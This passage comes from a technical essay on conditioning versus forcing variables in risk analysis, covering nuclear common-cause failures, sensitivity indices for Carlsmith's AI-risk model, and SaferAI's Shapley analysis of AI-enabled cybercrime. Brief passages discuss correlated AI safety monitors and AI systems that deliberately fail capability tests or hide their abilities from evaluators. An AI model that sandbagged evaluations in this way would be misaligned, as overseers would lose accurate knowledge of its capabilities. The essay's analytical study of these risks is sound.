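B_down = shared or u_B < 0.009
```

Both pumps are now down with probability 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.00108, about eleven times the figure for independent pumps.

An engineer who finds pump A failed has learned something about pump B. There is a 10% chance that the shared fault is to blame, in which case B has failed too. Otherwise B has only its own 0.9% chance of failure. If a crew switches A off for planned maintenance, the shared fault is no more likely than before:

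```
P(B down | A down)     = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.009 = 0.108
P(B down | do(A down)) = 0.001 + 0.009         = 0.010
```

So pump B is down with probability 10.8% if pump A is found failed and 1.0% if A is switched off, although A is out of action and B is the same machine in both cases. The difference comes from the shared fault, which is a confounder. Finding A failed is evidence of that fault, but switching A off is not, because it overwrites the line that made A's state depend on the fault.

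The same choice arises in calculating risk achievement worth, because assuming that a pump is down leaves open why it is down. *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications*, by Bäckström, He and colleagues (2026) at the software company RiskSpectrum, describes three options. The analyst can force pump A down and leave the shared causes at their usual probabilities, condition on its failure by updating those probabilities as if the pump had been found failed, or in effect force the shared fault by assuming that every shared cause involving the pump has occurred. For the two pumps on their own, these options give a risk achievement worth of about 9, 100 and 925. Bäckström and colleagues let users choose, but suggest the third option for removing a whole system, for example, since it ensures that no part of the system still works.

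### The regulator's rule

NRC analysts face this choice when they assess incidents at American plants. Their handbook, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), gives an example with three emergency diesel generators, any one of which is enough. If a generator has failed, the analyst marks its failure as true in the model, and the software recalculates the probability of common-cause failure given that failure. If the generator was out for planned maintenance, the analyst marks a separate maintenance event instead, and the shared causes keep their usual probabilities.

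| Situation | Chance of losing all generators through common-cause failures |
|---|---|
| All three in service | 0.010% |
| One out for planned maintenance | 0.025% |
| One found failed | 0.39% |

These figures leave out the chance that the generators all fail for separate reasons. Maintenance raises the risk only because two generators have to fail instead of three. After an observed failure, the risk is about 16 times as high as during maintenance, because the other generators may share the cause. The NRC thus conditions on a failure but treats maintenance as an intervention, although the handbook calls both results "conditional" probabilities.

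Plant operators have often disputed the rule for failures by arguing that a particular failure was isolated. In one case the NRC describes, a generator failed to start because paint had stuck two parts of its fuel mechanism. Nobody had recently painted the other generator, but the NRC still treated the cause as one the generators could share. It reasoned that staff had not properly checked that the painted generator worked after maintenance, and that the same lapse could have disabled the other one in a different way. The NRC admits that its adjusted probabilities may be too high or too low, since they come from failures with many different causes, but argues that making no adjustment would underestimate the risk.

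The NRC also gives no credit if the other generators later pass a test, because it is judging how dangerous the operator's lapse was. If every success counted, any incident that stopped short of core damage would have a risk of zero. A forecast of whether the generators will start tonight should count the test, since passing it is good evidence that they will. Bäckström and colleagues describe a tool that monitors a plant's current risk and drops the adjustment for common-cause failure when a user records that the related components have passed a test.

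### When to condition and when to force

Conditioning is the right query for diagnosis, forecasting and early warning, which all use evidence to learn about the system. An engineer who finds that pump A has failed and wants to know whether B will work should use the conditional figure of 10.8%. A's failure is also a valuable warning sign because it raises the probability of the shared fault from 0.1% to 10%. This is true even though protecting A from its own separate faults would not help B.

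Forcing is the right query for choosing an action. A manager deciding whether to take A out of service next Tuesday should use the 1.0%, assuming the maintenance schedule does not depend on the pump's condition. If the crew switched A off because it was making a strange noise, the outage is evidence of the shared fault, and the forecast for B should get worse.

In a simple model of a car's camera by Gansch and colleagues, bright scenes go with fewer missed objects, but only because the weather affects both brightness and visibility. A designer who relied on that correlation would brighten the images, which raises the share of missed objects from 5.5% to 5.66%. Setting the brightness directly in the model shows that medium brightness works best, and a design based on that result lowers the share to 5.39%.

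Many decisions require conditioning first and then intervening. After finding that A has failed, the engineer should keep only the runs in which A failed and then force each possible response in those runs. Replacing A leaves B's chance of being down at 10.8%, because it doesn't repair B. Testing B, and repairing it if necessary, removes most of that risk.

The same arithmetic applies to AI safeguards that share a weakness. Suppose a company checks its AI system's actions with two monitors built on the same language model. Each monitor misses 1% of dangerous actions, and a tenth of those misses come from a shared blind spot. If an audit finds an action that the first monitor missed, the chance that the second missed it too is 10.8%, so the company should look for a blind spot. But if the company switches the first monitor off to save money, the second still misses only 1% of dangerous actions.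 Dangerous actions then get past the checks about nine times as often as before, whereas an analyst who conditioned on the first monitor's misses would wrongly estimate 100 times. Forcing also shows that fixing the shared blind spot would help more than fixing the first monitor's separate misses. Eliminating all of those separate misses would lower the share of dangerous actions that get past both monitors from 0.108% to 0.1%, while removing the blind spot would lower it to 0.008%.

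## Variance decomposition of the Carlsmith model

Analysts often rank a model's inputs by how much of the output's variance each one explains. This can give a misleading ranking of levers even when the model has no confounder, because it measures how uncertain people are about an input, which may have little to do with how much risk someone could remove by changing it. The difference is easy to see in the Carlsmith model of AI catastrophe, which simply multiplies its inputs together.

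Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Content | Probability |
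|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
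| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of the six probabilities is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but did not change the six probabilities. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also regards the product as a lower bound, since AI systems could cause a catastrophe of this kind even if one of the premises were false.

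As a fault tree, the argument is a single AND gate with six inputs. Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so multiplying them does not assume that the six events are independent. For example, the 65% for high-impact failures applies only to futures in which alignment turned out to be difficult.

### Sampling the reviewers' disagreement

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that employed Carlsmith, asked outside reviewers for their own numbers. In the twelve published reviews, estimates of the overall risk range from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

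The MTAIR project (Modelling Transformative AI Risk) built a simulation from this disagreement in Analytica, a visual modelling program. For each premise, the model fits a logit-normal distribution to the reviewers' answers. The log-odds of the probability, log(p/(1−p)), follow a bell curve, so every draw falls between 0 and 1. The distribution has the same median as the reviewers' answers and the same variance in log-odds. The model then draws a probability for each premise independently and multiplies the six. Half of the resulting risks were below 1%, and a tenth were above 15%.

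The MTAIR modellers also started from Carlsmith's numbers and gradually widened the distributions around them. The median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the modellers explain that greater uncertainty doesn't make the world safer, because the mean risk hardly moves. If each of six factors is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, a typical draw has three of each, and their product is 2.0%. The mean product is 0.6 to the sixth power, or 4.7%. A simulator that drew the factors and then sampled whether catastrophe followed would end in catastrophe in 4.7% of runs, so the mean is the probability that matters for a decision.

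*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay by a health economist who writes as Froolow, drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same kind of spread. Froolow surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using an adapted version of the six questions that assumed someone builds the AI. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. Froolow then ran 5,000 simulations, each picking one respondent's answer at random for every question. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%, and about half were below 3%. Froolow concludes that we probably live in a low-risk world and that funders should spend much more on finding out whether we do.

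Froolow's simulated risks are skewed, and their geometric mean of 1.6% understates the chance of catastrophe, which is their average. Around 5% of the simulated worlds have a risk of 50% or more, and they pull the average far above the geometric mean. Because the simulation draws the answers independently, the average has to be close to 18.7%. The essay acknowledges that a few very dangerous worlds balance the many safe ones, and says that most cost-effective safety work is worth doing even at its lower figure.

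Both simulations assume that someone's answer to one question carries no information about their answers to the others. The MTAIR modellers say that the true covariances are probably not zero, and Froolow calls the sampling method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Among the nine reviewers of Carlsmith's report who gave a number for every premise, those who were pessimistic about one premise tended to be pessimistic about others. As a result, the average risk is 5.6% if a reviewer is picked at random separately for each premise, but 11.2% if all six numbers come from the same reviewer. The indices below also assume independence, and dependent inputs need different ones.

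### First-order and total indices

Variance decomposition divides the variance of a model's output among its inputs. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding published the underlying mathematics in 1948. For two inputs, it splits the output into four pieces:

```
Y = average + effect of X_1 alone + effect of X_2 alone + interaction
```

If the inputs are independent, the pieces are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of Y. With more inputs, every combination of them has its own piece. Ilya Sobol later used these pieces to define sensitivity indices, and in 1996 Toshimitsu Homma and Andrea Saltelli introduced the total index, which includes every piece that involves a given input.

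The two indices in common use are

```
first-order index:  S_i = Var( E[Y | X_i] ) / Var(Y)
total index:        T_i = E[ Var(Y | all inputs except X_i) ] / Var(Y)
```

The first-order index is the share of the output's variance explained by knowing X_i alone. To find it, the analyst fixes X_i, averages the output over all other inputs, and measures how much that average varies as X_i changes. The total index is the share of the variance that remains, on average, when every other input is known. When the inputs are independent, the total index is at least as large as the first-order index, and the difference is the part of X_i's influence that depends on the values of other inputs.

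Computing these averages directly would take a batch of runs for every value of every input. A Monte Carlo shortcut uses two independent tables of draws, with one column per input:

```
A, B = two independent tables with N rows each
for each input i:
    M = copy of A with column i taken from B
    S[i] = covariance(f(B), f(M)) / variance(f(A))
    T[i] = average((f(A) − f(M))²) / (2 × variance(f(A)))
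```

Matching rows of B and M share only input i, so any covariance between their outputs comes from that input and equals Var(E[Y | X_i]). Matching rows of A and M share every input except i, so half the average squared difference between their outputs is the variance that input i causes when the others stay fixed. The same pairing reduced noise in the treaty simulator, but there the modeller forced a lever instead of redrawing an uncertain parameter. With 10,000 rows and six premises, the method takes 80,000 evaluations of the model.

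Here too the modeller should record the computed risk, because a final random draw for catastrophe would add variance and make every premise look less important.

### The formula for a product

For a model that only multiplies, the indices have exact formulas. Let Y be the product of independent factors X_1 to X_k, where X_i has mean m_i and standard deviation s_i. The coefficient of variation, c_i = s_i / m_i, expresses the spread as a fraction of the mean. Write M for the product of all the means, which is also the mean of Y. Then

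```
E[Y²]  = product of (m_j² + s_j²) = M² × product of (1 + c_j²)
Var(Y) = E[Y²] − M² = M² × (product of (1 + c_j²) − 1)
```

Once X_i is known, the expected output is X_i multiplied by the means of the other factors, or X_i × M / m_i. The variance of that expression is M² c_i². Dividing by Var(Y) cancels M²:

```
S_i = c_i² / (product of (1 + c_j²) − 1)
```

For the total index, suppose that every factor except X_i is known. The remaining variance is s_i² times the product of the other factors' squares. Averaging over the other factors and dividing by Var(Y) gives

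```
T_i = c_i² × product over j ≠ i of (1 + c_j²)  /  (product of (1 + c_j²) − 1)
```

Only the coefficients of variation appear in these formulas, so a factor that everyone agrees on gets an index of zero whatever its value.

In a two-factor example, the first factor has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so c² is 0.5625. The second has a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so c² is 0.0028. The denominator is 1.5625 × 1.0028 − 1 = 0.567.

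| | First factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 99.2% | 0.5% |
| Total index | 99.5% | 0.8% |
| Average risk now | 38% | 38% |
| Average risk after halving the factor | 19% | 19% |

The first factor explains nearly all the variance, yet halving either factor halves the risk. The indices differ because people are much less certain about the first factor than about the second. Confounding does not contribute to the difference, since neither factor has a cause in the program.

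### The premise at the bottom of the ranking

The same formulas apply to Carlsmith's six premises, using the answers of the nine reviewers and drawing each premise from a randomly chosen reviewer:

| Premise | Lowest and highest answer | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment | 0.5%, 95% | 21% | 40% |
| Alignment difficulty | 0.1%, 80% | 17% | 34% |
| High-impact failures | 10%, 90% | 13% | 28% |
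| Timelines | 25%, 90% | 7% | 16% |
| Incentives | 20%, 90% | 7% | 16% |
| Catastrophe | 50%, 98% | 2% | 5% |

The first-order indices add up to 67% of the variance. The other third comes from interactions, since a high answer on one premise matters more when the other answers are high too.

The final premise ranks lowest because most reviewers thought permanent disempowerment would almost certainly be an existential catastrophe. But setting its probability to zero would remove all of the risk in the model. A funder who read the table as a list of priorities would ignore a premise that the whole result depends on.

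Setting the probability of any of the six premises to zero eliminates the risk, so this does not produce a ranking either. To rank levers, the modeller has to estimate how far someone could move each premise, and at what cost. Suppose one research programme could lower the probability of the last premise by a fifth, from 95% to 76%, and another could lower the probability of disempowerment by a tenth, from 40% to 36%. With Carlsmith's numbers, the first programme reduces the risk from 5.1% to 4.1% and the second reduces it to 4.6%. The first is twice as effective, although it works on the premise with the smallest index. This calculation assumes that changing one premise leaves the other conditional probabilities the same, which is a causal claim that needs its own defence.

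It isn't obvious that anyone could change the probability of the last premise that much. Carlsmith points out that disempowerment would be less of a loss if the AI systems that took power went on to create a good future. Developers might therefore lower the probability by ensuring that even badly aligned systems keep some concern for human welfare. But the premise also involves a judgement about which futures are good, which no research programme can set. The variance table doesn't help show how far the probability could be changed, because it contains no information about what anyone can change.

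A premise's index also depends on whom the modeller asks. The forecasting company Good Judgment put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, and 20 of them gave a number for every premise. Their answers on the last premise ran from 0.1% to 100%. Repeating the calculation with their answers moves that premise from last place to third, with a total index of 33%. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports that after the group had discussed the questions and updated its forecasts, its median answers implied a probability of about 0.5% for full disempowerment and 0.2% for existential catastrophe. The group therefore thought the last premise was more likely false than true. In the model, halving that premise's probability still halves the risk for either panel.

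### Which uncertainty to research first

Variance methods are still useful, because people often need to decide what to find out before they decide what to do. The total variance always splits into two parts:

```
Var(Y) = Var( E[Y | X_i] ) + E[ Var(Y | X_i) ]
```

The second part is the variance that would remain, on average, after learning X_i. The first-order index is therefore the share of the variance that learning X_i is expected to remove. It ranks research topics correctly for a forecaster who only wants to minimize the average squared error of the risk estimate.

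The indices also help check a model. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves et al., 2026) describes engineers using sensitivity analysis to identify the dominant variables and check that a simulation is physically realistic. If an obscure parameter explains half the variance in a risk simulator, there may be a bug, or someone may have entered far too wide a range for that parameter.

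Froolow recommends research on similar grounds. The essay compares simulated worlds with a risk below 3% to those with a risk above 35% and looks for the questions whose answers differ most between the two groups. For catastrophes in which people lose control of the AI, Froolow chooses the question of whether the AI's power would grow until it disempowered humanity, although the essay's summary instead gives the question of whether alignment turns out to be easy. These two premises also have the highest indices among Carlsmith's nine reviewers. Froolow argues that learning which kind of world we live in could save trillions of dollars on unnecessary precautions.

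That last argument is about money and decisions, so variance alone can't settle it. Decision analysts use the value of information, which is how much better someone could expect to do by learning a quantity before choosing. If L(a) is the loss from choosing action a, the value of learning X is

```
VOI(X) = min over a of E[L(a)]  −  E[ min over a of E[L(a) | X] ]
```

The first term is the expected loss from the best choice today. The second is the expected loss if the decision-maker makes the best choice after learning X.

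Return to the two factors, and suppose that the first is equally likely to be 0.10 or 0.70 and the second is equally likely to be 0.90 or 1.00. These values have the means and standard deviations given earlier. A government can sign a treaty that halves the risk, but it considers the treaty's costs as bad as 15 percentage points of risk. The losses, in points, are:

| What the government knows | Don't sign | Sign |
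|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 38.0 | 34.0 |
| First factor is 0.10 | 9.5 | 19.8 |
| First factor is 0.70 | 66.5 | 48.3 |
| Second factor is 0.90 | 36.0 | 33.0 |
| Second factor is 1.00 | 40.0 | 35.0 |

Without more information, the government should sign, and its expected loss is 34 points. If it could learn the first factor, it would sign only when that factor was 0.70. Its expected loss would then fall to 28.9 points, the average of 9.5 and 48.3, so the information is worth 5.1 points. Learning the second factor is worth nothing, because the government would sign either way.

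In this case, the value of information gives the same ranking as the variance. But if the treaty cost only 2 points, the government should sign even when the first factor is 0.10. Learning the factor's value would be worth nothing to this decision, although the factor would still explain 99.2% of the variance. Information has value only if it could change what someone does, and the variance formula doesn't include actions. Other measures of spread, such as the delta index, don't include them either.

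*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how a group of AI risk sceptics and a group of people concerned about the risk spent eight weeks looking for "cruxes" in their disagreement. Cruxes were short-term indicators, usually resolving by 2030, that each group expected to change its estimate of the risk the most. Expected change in an estimate resembles the first-order index. It shows which news would matter most to a forecaster, but an indicator that changes everyone's estimate might not change any government's best policy.

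### A map with two kinds of sensitivity

Herrington (2026), in *We made a map of the doom debate*, presents an online tool from AI Safety Camp, a research programme, that lets users explore both kinds of question. Users enter their own probabilities in a tree of scenarios. The first branch separates worlds in which AI makes a catastrophe more likely from worlds in which it doesn't. Further branches distinguish, for example, danger from a single AI system from danger from several. At each split, the tool weights the risk in each branch by the branch's probability and adds the results:

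```
P(E) = P(A) × P(E | A) + P(not A) × P(E | not A)
```

The tool's sensitivity analysis takes the derivative of the overall risk with respect to each number the user has set. Suppose a user gives a 70% probability to worlds where AI makes catastrophe more likely, and sets the risk of catastrophe at 20% in those worlds and 2% in the others. The overall risk is then 14.6%. Raising the risk in the first group of worlds from 20% to 21% adds 0.7 percentage points to the overall risk, while raising the probability of those worlds from 70% to 71% adds 0.18.

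This derivative corresponds to Birnbaum importance in a fault tree. It depends on the size of the step but not on how uncertain the user is about each number. In Carlsmith's product, a ten-point cut in the probability of disempowerment (40%) lowers the risk by 1.3 points, while the same cut in the last premise (95%) lowers it by 0.5. The last premise again ranks lowest, but now because ten points is a quarter of 40% and only about a tenth of 95%.

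In a separate feature, users can enter a range for each number. The tool can treat the ends of each range as the 10th and 90th percentiles, draw values independently, and show how much narrowing one range would reduce the overall uncertainty. A user can therefore see in one place that a number strongly affects the result but is hardly worth researching, or the reverse.

Neither feature identifies levers. Nobody can set P(A), which is the user's degree of belief about what kind of world this is. The gap between the two branches' risks, 20% and 2% in the example, is also not the effect of building AI, because the two kinds of world may differ in other ways. One reader of Herrington's post objected that the tree left out whether governments would adopt something like a strong treaty banning the technology and how hard alignment is, the two things most closely tied to that reader's own estimate.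 Adding both would put a lever (the treaty) and an uncertain parameter (the difficulty of alignment) in the same tree, and the modeller would have to decide whether the first depends on the second.

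## Shapley attribution in SaferAI's cyber risk models

A variance ranking depends on how uncertain people are about each input. The research organisation SaferAI instead asked how much of any increase in cybercrime damage due to AI comes from more attackers, more attacks per attacker, a higher success rate, and more damage per successful attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) answers this with Shapley values, which in this case compare the model's results under forced settings of these factors. The study uses conditioning to measure uncertainty, and there the way it samples experts can introduce a confounder.

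### Nine scenarios and four factors

The study covers nine kinds of attack. At one end, an amateur tricks a small company into paying an invoice to the wrong account. At the other, a national spy agency steals missile designs. In between are data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, attacks that knock websites offline, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large electricity networks. In each scenario, the risk is the expected damage in dollars per year:

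```
risk = actors × attempts per actor × P(success) × damage per success
```

For ransomware attacks on small companies, Murray and colleagues estimate that without AI, 10 criminal groups each make 200 attempts per year, 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, most of it for recovery rather than ransom. These estimates imply losses of about $102 million a year.

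The probability of success is itself a product, because an attack has to complete a series of steps, such as getting into the network, gaining administrator rights (privilege escalation) and spreading to other machines (lateral movement). The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Experts estimate each step's chance of success given that the previous one succeeded, much as Carlsmith did with his premises.

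To estimate how AI changes each factor, the study uses Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws that companies paid people to find. Experts estimate each factor's value if attackers had full use of an AI system that can solve every problem up to a certain difficulty. The study then compares a baseline without AI, the best AI systems of October 2025, and a hypothetical system that solves even the hardest problems the study uses. The October 2025 level is already out of date. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task that leading models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since done much better than that trend.

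Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effects of AI in the small-company ransomware scenario. They gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range, then discussed their answers and revised them. One such exercise costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment* (2026), a forum post by SaferAI. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five security experts. They also did this for the ransomware scenario, to compare the results with the human panel's. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of actors, were up to 70% lower. The human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated panel's, so the figures for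 the other eight scenarios may be too low.

### Benchmark scores at the root

SaferAI models each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect variables and each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. The benchmark scores are the root nodes, which have no arrows pointing to them, so conditioning on a score and forcing it give the same answer inside the network. The same is true of the difficulty of alignment in the treaty simulator.

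Outside the network, conditioning on a test score and intervening on it give different results, because the score is only evidence of what an AI system can do. A developer who trained a system to fail Cybench on purpose would lower its score without making it less useful to attackers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) discusses a related problem. If evaluators fail to bring out a system's full abilities, or the system hides them, every model that uses the scores will underestimate the risk. The score is therefore useful for forecasting risk but is not a lever for reducing it. To represent a lever such as limiting the system's hacking skills, the modeller would have to add the underlying capability as a variable that affects both the score and the attacks.

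### Dividing an increase among its causes

Suppose that AI doubles the number of actors and multiplies the damage per success by 1.5, so that risk triples from 1 to 3. How much of the increase of 2 is due to the extra actors? The answer depends on which change comes first:

| Order | Added by actors | Added by damage |
|---|---|---|
| Actors change first | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Damage changes first | 1.50 | 0.50 |
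| Average | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The extra actors add more if they come second, because each of their successes then costs more. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed taking the average over all orders in 1953, as a way to divide the gains of a coalition among its members:

```
φ_i = average over all orders of [ v(earlier factors and i) − v(earlier factors) ]
```

The function v is the value function, the rule that says what a set of factors is worth before the others are added. In the example, v is the risk when the factors in the set have their AI-assisted values and the rest have their baseline values. Shapley proved that only this way of dividing the total satisfies four axioms:

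- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Symmetry: two factors that always add the same amount get equal shares.
- Null player: a factor that never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two value functions, each factor's share is the sum of its shares under the two.

Murray and colleagues give the first two as reasons for using Shapley values. The axioms guarantee a consistent division of v, but the modeller must still choose v, and that choice is contentious when the inputs depend on one another.

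### Why logarithms simplify the sum

The study divides the logarithm of risk instead of the risk itself. Write B_i for the mean of factor i at baseline and U_i for its mean with AI. The value of a set z is then

```
v(z) = sum over i in z of log U_i  +  sum over i not in z of log B_i
```

Adding factor i to any set replaces log B_i with log U_i and leaves every other term alone. The change is log(U_i / B_i) whether the factor comes first, last or in between, so averaging over orders makes no difference:

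```
φ_i = log(U_i / B_i)
```

Each factor's Shapley value is the logarithm of the amount by which AI multiplies that factor, so it can be calculated without going through the 24 possible orders of the four factors. The researchers convert the values to percentages by dividing each one by the sum of all the absolute values.

Suppose that AI multiplies the four factors by 2, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.1, so that risk rises to 3.96 times its baseline. The last column shows how far risk would fall from that level if someone returned one factor to its baseline and left the others as they were, which is a cut of 1 − 1/gain:

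| Factor | Gain | Share of the increase | Cut in risk from undoing this gain alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 2.0 | 50% | 50% |
| Success probability | 1.5 | 29% | 33% |
| Attempts per actor | 1.2 | 13% | 17% |
| Damage per success | 1.1 | 7% | 9% |

Both columns come from forced comparisons, and within one scenario they rank the factors in the same order as long as every gain is above 1. The shares add up to 100%, apart from rounding, but the cuts add up to 109% because each cut assumes that the other three gains are still in place.

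The percentages also don't show how large the increase was. Each factor would get a 25% share whether AI multiplied every factor by 1.01 or by 10. This limits comparisons between scenarios, which the researchers give as their reason for converting to percentages. Suppose that risk rises by 10% in one scenario and tenfold in another. Undoing AI's effect on a factor with an 80% share of the first increase would cut that scenario's risk by 7%, while doing the same for a factor with a 20% share of the second would cut that scenario's risk by 37%.

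### Findings and negative shares

No factor dominates across the nine scenarios. The same factor can account for much of the increase in risk in one scenario and reduce the risk in another. The number of attempts per actor is never the largest driver. The simulated experts explained this by saying that attacking more often would attract the police and require infrastructure that attackers would lack.

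The risk attributions for individual attack steps also vary. In the small-company ransomware scenario, *Quantitative AI risk assessment* reports that with the AI of late 2025, privilege escalation accounts for most of the rise in the probability of success, and lateral movement accounts for very little. With AI that solves all of the test problems, the steps contribute more evenly.

Some shares are negative, which on its face means that AI makes attackers worse at something. In the espionage scenario, all four factors fall when attackers use the AI of late 2025. Murray and colleagues give two explanations. The simulated experts often argued that current tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline estimates had, and this can lower a mean even when the best guess rises. The study computes the mean of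 an unbounded quantity as

```
mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6
```

With some made-up numbers:

| | Lowest | Most likely | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1 | 2 | 15 | 4 |
| With AI | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The most likely value rises by half, but the mean falls by a quarter because the long upper tail is gone. The factor's Shapley value is therefore log(3/4), which is negative. An analyst who took this literally would conclude that AI was hindering attackers, when the simulated expert had only become more confident. Small positive shares are also suspect, since the same narrowing of the expert's estimate could have shrunk them.

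### Sources of increase and choices of defence

A commenter on the forum post asked whether the detailed models were worth building. SaferAI replied that one of the models' main purposes, and the goal of the Shapley analysis, was to attribute the total risk to individual factors, which can help in deciding which mitigations to prioritise. The attribution shows where AI has changed the threat, but it doesn't rank defences, because a defence can work without undoing what AI did.

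In the example above, damage per success accounts for only 7% of the increase, but halving it would halve the risk, as much as reversing the whole increase in actors would. In the baseline for small-company ransomware, recovery makes up $650,000 of the $815,000 cost of a successful attack. If reliable backups halved the recovery cost, they would cut both damage and risk by 40%. The reduction would be the same even if AI had no effect on damage and the factor's share was zero. The null player axiom is reasonable for dividing credit for an increase, but a defender who used it to set priorities would ignore every weakness that existed before AI.

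*Quantitative AI risk assessment* also ranks attack steps by how often attackers fail at them. It uses surprisal, which is the logarithm of 1/p for a step with success probability p, and converts each step's surprisal to a share of the total. This is also a forced comparison, because making a step certain to succeed multiplies the attack's overall chance of success by 1/p. Surprisal is therefore the logarithm of the step's risk achievement worth, the measure nuclear engineers use to find what they most need to protect. In the ransomware baseline, attackers who get as far as lateral movement succeed at it 65% of the time, so removing that obstacle would multiply the risk by 1.54. Privilege escalation is a bigger obstacle than lateral movement without AI, but a smaller one with the AI of late 2025. This fits the Shapley result, since AI had mainly made privilege escalation easier.

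A company can use surprisal to decide which defences are most important to keep. To decide which defence to add, it needs to know how far it could lower each probability and what that would cost, as with Carlsmith's premises.

The factor table does not include safeguards in the AI systems as a lever. The study assumes that attackers have full access to a system's dangerous abilities. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets this access, but they left it out because attackers can still bypass the safeguards of leading models. A safeguard that worked would reduce all four gains, so its value would not appear in any single row.

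### The delta index and the choice of expert

For uncertainty, the study uses the delta index, a measure by the statistician Emanuele Borgonovo of how far the whole output distribution moves, on average, when one input is known:

```
δ_i = ½ × E[ ∫ | f(y) − f(y | X_i) | dy ]
```

Here f(y) is the distribution of risk over all runs, and f(y | X_i) is its distribution among runs in which factor i has a particular value. The integral is the area between the two curves. Half that area ranges from 0, when knowing the factor changes nothing, to 1, when the curves don't overlap. The first-order index measures only changes in the average, while the delta index responds to any change in the distribution. This is useful for cyber damage, where a few extreme runs can account for most of the variance.

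Murray and colleagues find that knowing one factor is never enough to explain the distribution of total risk, and conclude that all four factors contribute similarly to the uncertainty. The conclusion doesn't follow from that observation alone, because no single premise explains the distribution in the Carlsmith model either, yet the premises' total indices range from 5% to 40%.

There is also a problem with conditioning on a factor in these runs. Murray and colleagues do not raise it, but it follows from their sampling method. Each run picks one expert at random and takes every factor from that expert's estimates:

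```
e    = one expert, chosen at random
X_1  = draw from e's distribution for factor 1
X_2  = draw from e's distribution for factor 2
risk = X_1 × X_2
```

The researchers do this with good reason, to preserve the correlations between an expert's answers. Mixing different reviewers' answers halved the average risk in Carlsmith's case. But it also makes the expert a confounder, because the expert is a common cause of all the factors. If some experts give high answers throughout and others give low ones, a run with many actors probably comes from a pessimist, so it will tend to have a high success probability and high damage too.

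Suppose there are two experts and two factors. One expert answers 10 for both factors, and the other answers 1 for both, with no uncertainty.

| First factor | Risk when conditioning | Risk when forcing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 55 |
| 1 | 1 | 5.5 |

If we keep only the runs in which the first factor is 10, they all come from the first expert, so the second factor is also 10 and the risk is 100. If we instead force the first factor to 10 in every run, the second is 10 in half of the runs and 1 in the rest, so the average risk is 55. Under conditioning, raising the first factor from 1 to 10 appears to add 99 points of risk, twice the 49.5 points it adds when we force the change.

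The delta index has the same problem. In this example both factors score 0.5, but they would score 0.25 if each run chose an expert separately for each factor. Suppose the experts also answer a third question, again with 10 and 1, and the program never uses the answer. That answer also has a delta index of 0.5 because it shows which expert the run chose, even though forcing it to any value would not change the program's output.

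This kind of confounding pushes the indices of different factors closer together, since each factor partly reflects the same thing. It could therefore contribute to the finding that all four factors matter about equally. The effect is probably smaller in the actual study than in the example. The real experts gave wide ranges, so few single values can be traced to one expert, and the simulated experts behind most of the scenarios disagreed less than the human panel did. The distortion is likely to be largest in scenarios that use the human estimates, and for the quantities on which the human experts differed most, such as the number of actors.

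An analyst can check by recording which expert each run used, computing the delta index separately for each expert's runs and averaging the results. This adjusts for the confounder, but it requires the experts' ranges to overlap. The two experts' ranges in the example don't overlap, so nobody could recover the forced answer from the saved runs. The modeller would have to make new runs, drawing the first factor from one randomly chosen expert and the second from another.

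The conditioned figure is still right for some questions. If researchers discovered that there were as many attackers as the pessimist had predicted, they might reasonably take the pessimist's other answers more seriously. But if the police arrested half of the attackers, that would be no evidence about which expert was right about damage.

The Shapley values avoid this confounder because they replace each factor's mean directly. Single-expert sampling still affects them, though. In the example, the average risk is 50.5, but the study's formula divides up the product of the two average answers, which is 5.5 × 5.5 = 30.25. If both experts had put both factors at 1 before AI, the Shapley values would account for a 30-fold increase, while the simulated risk would have risen 50-fold.

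### Links the network leaves out

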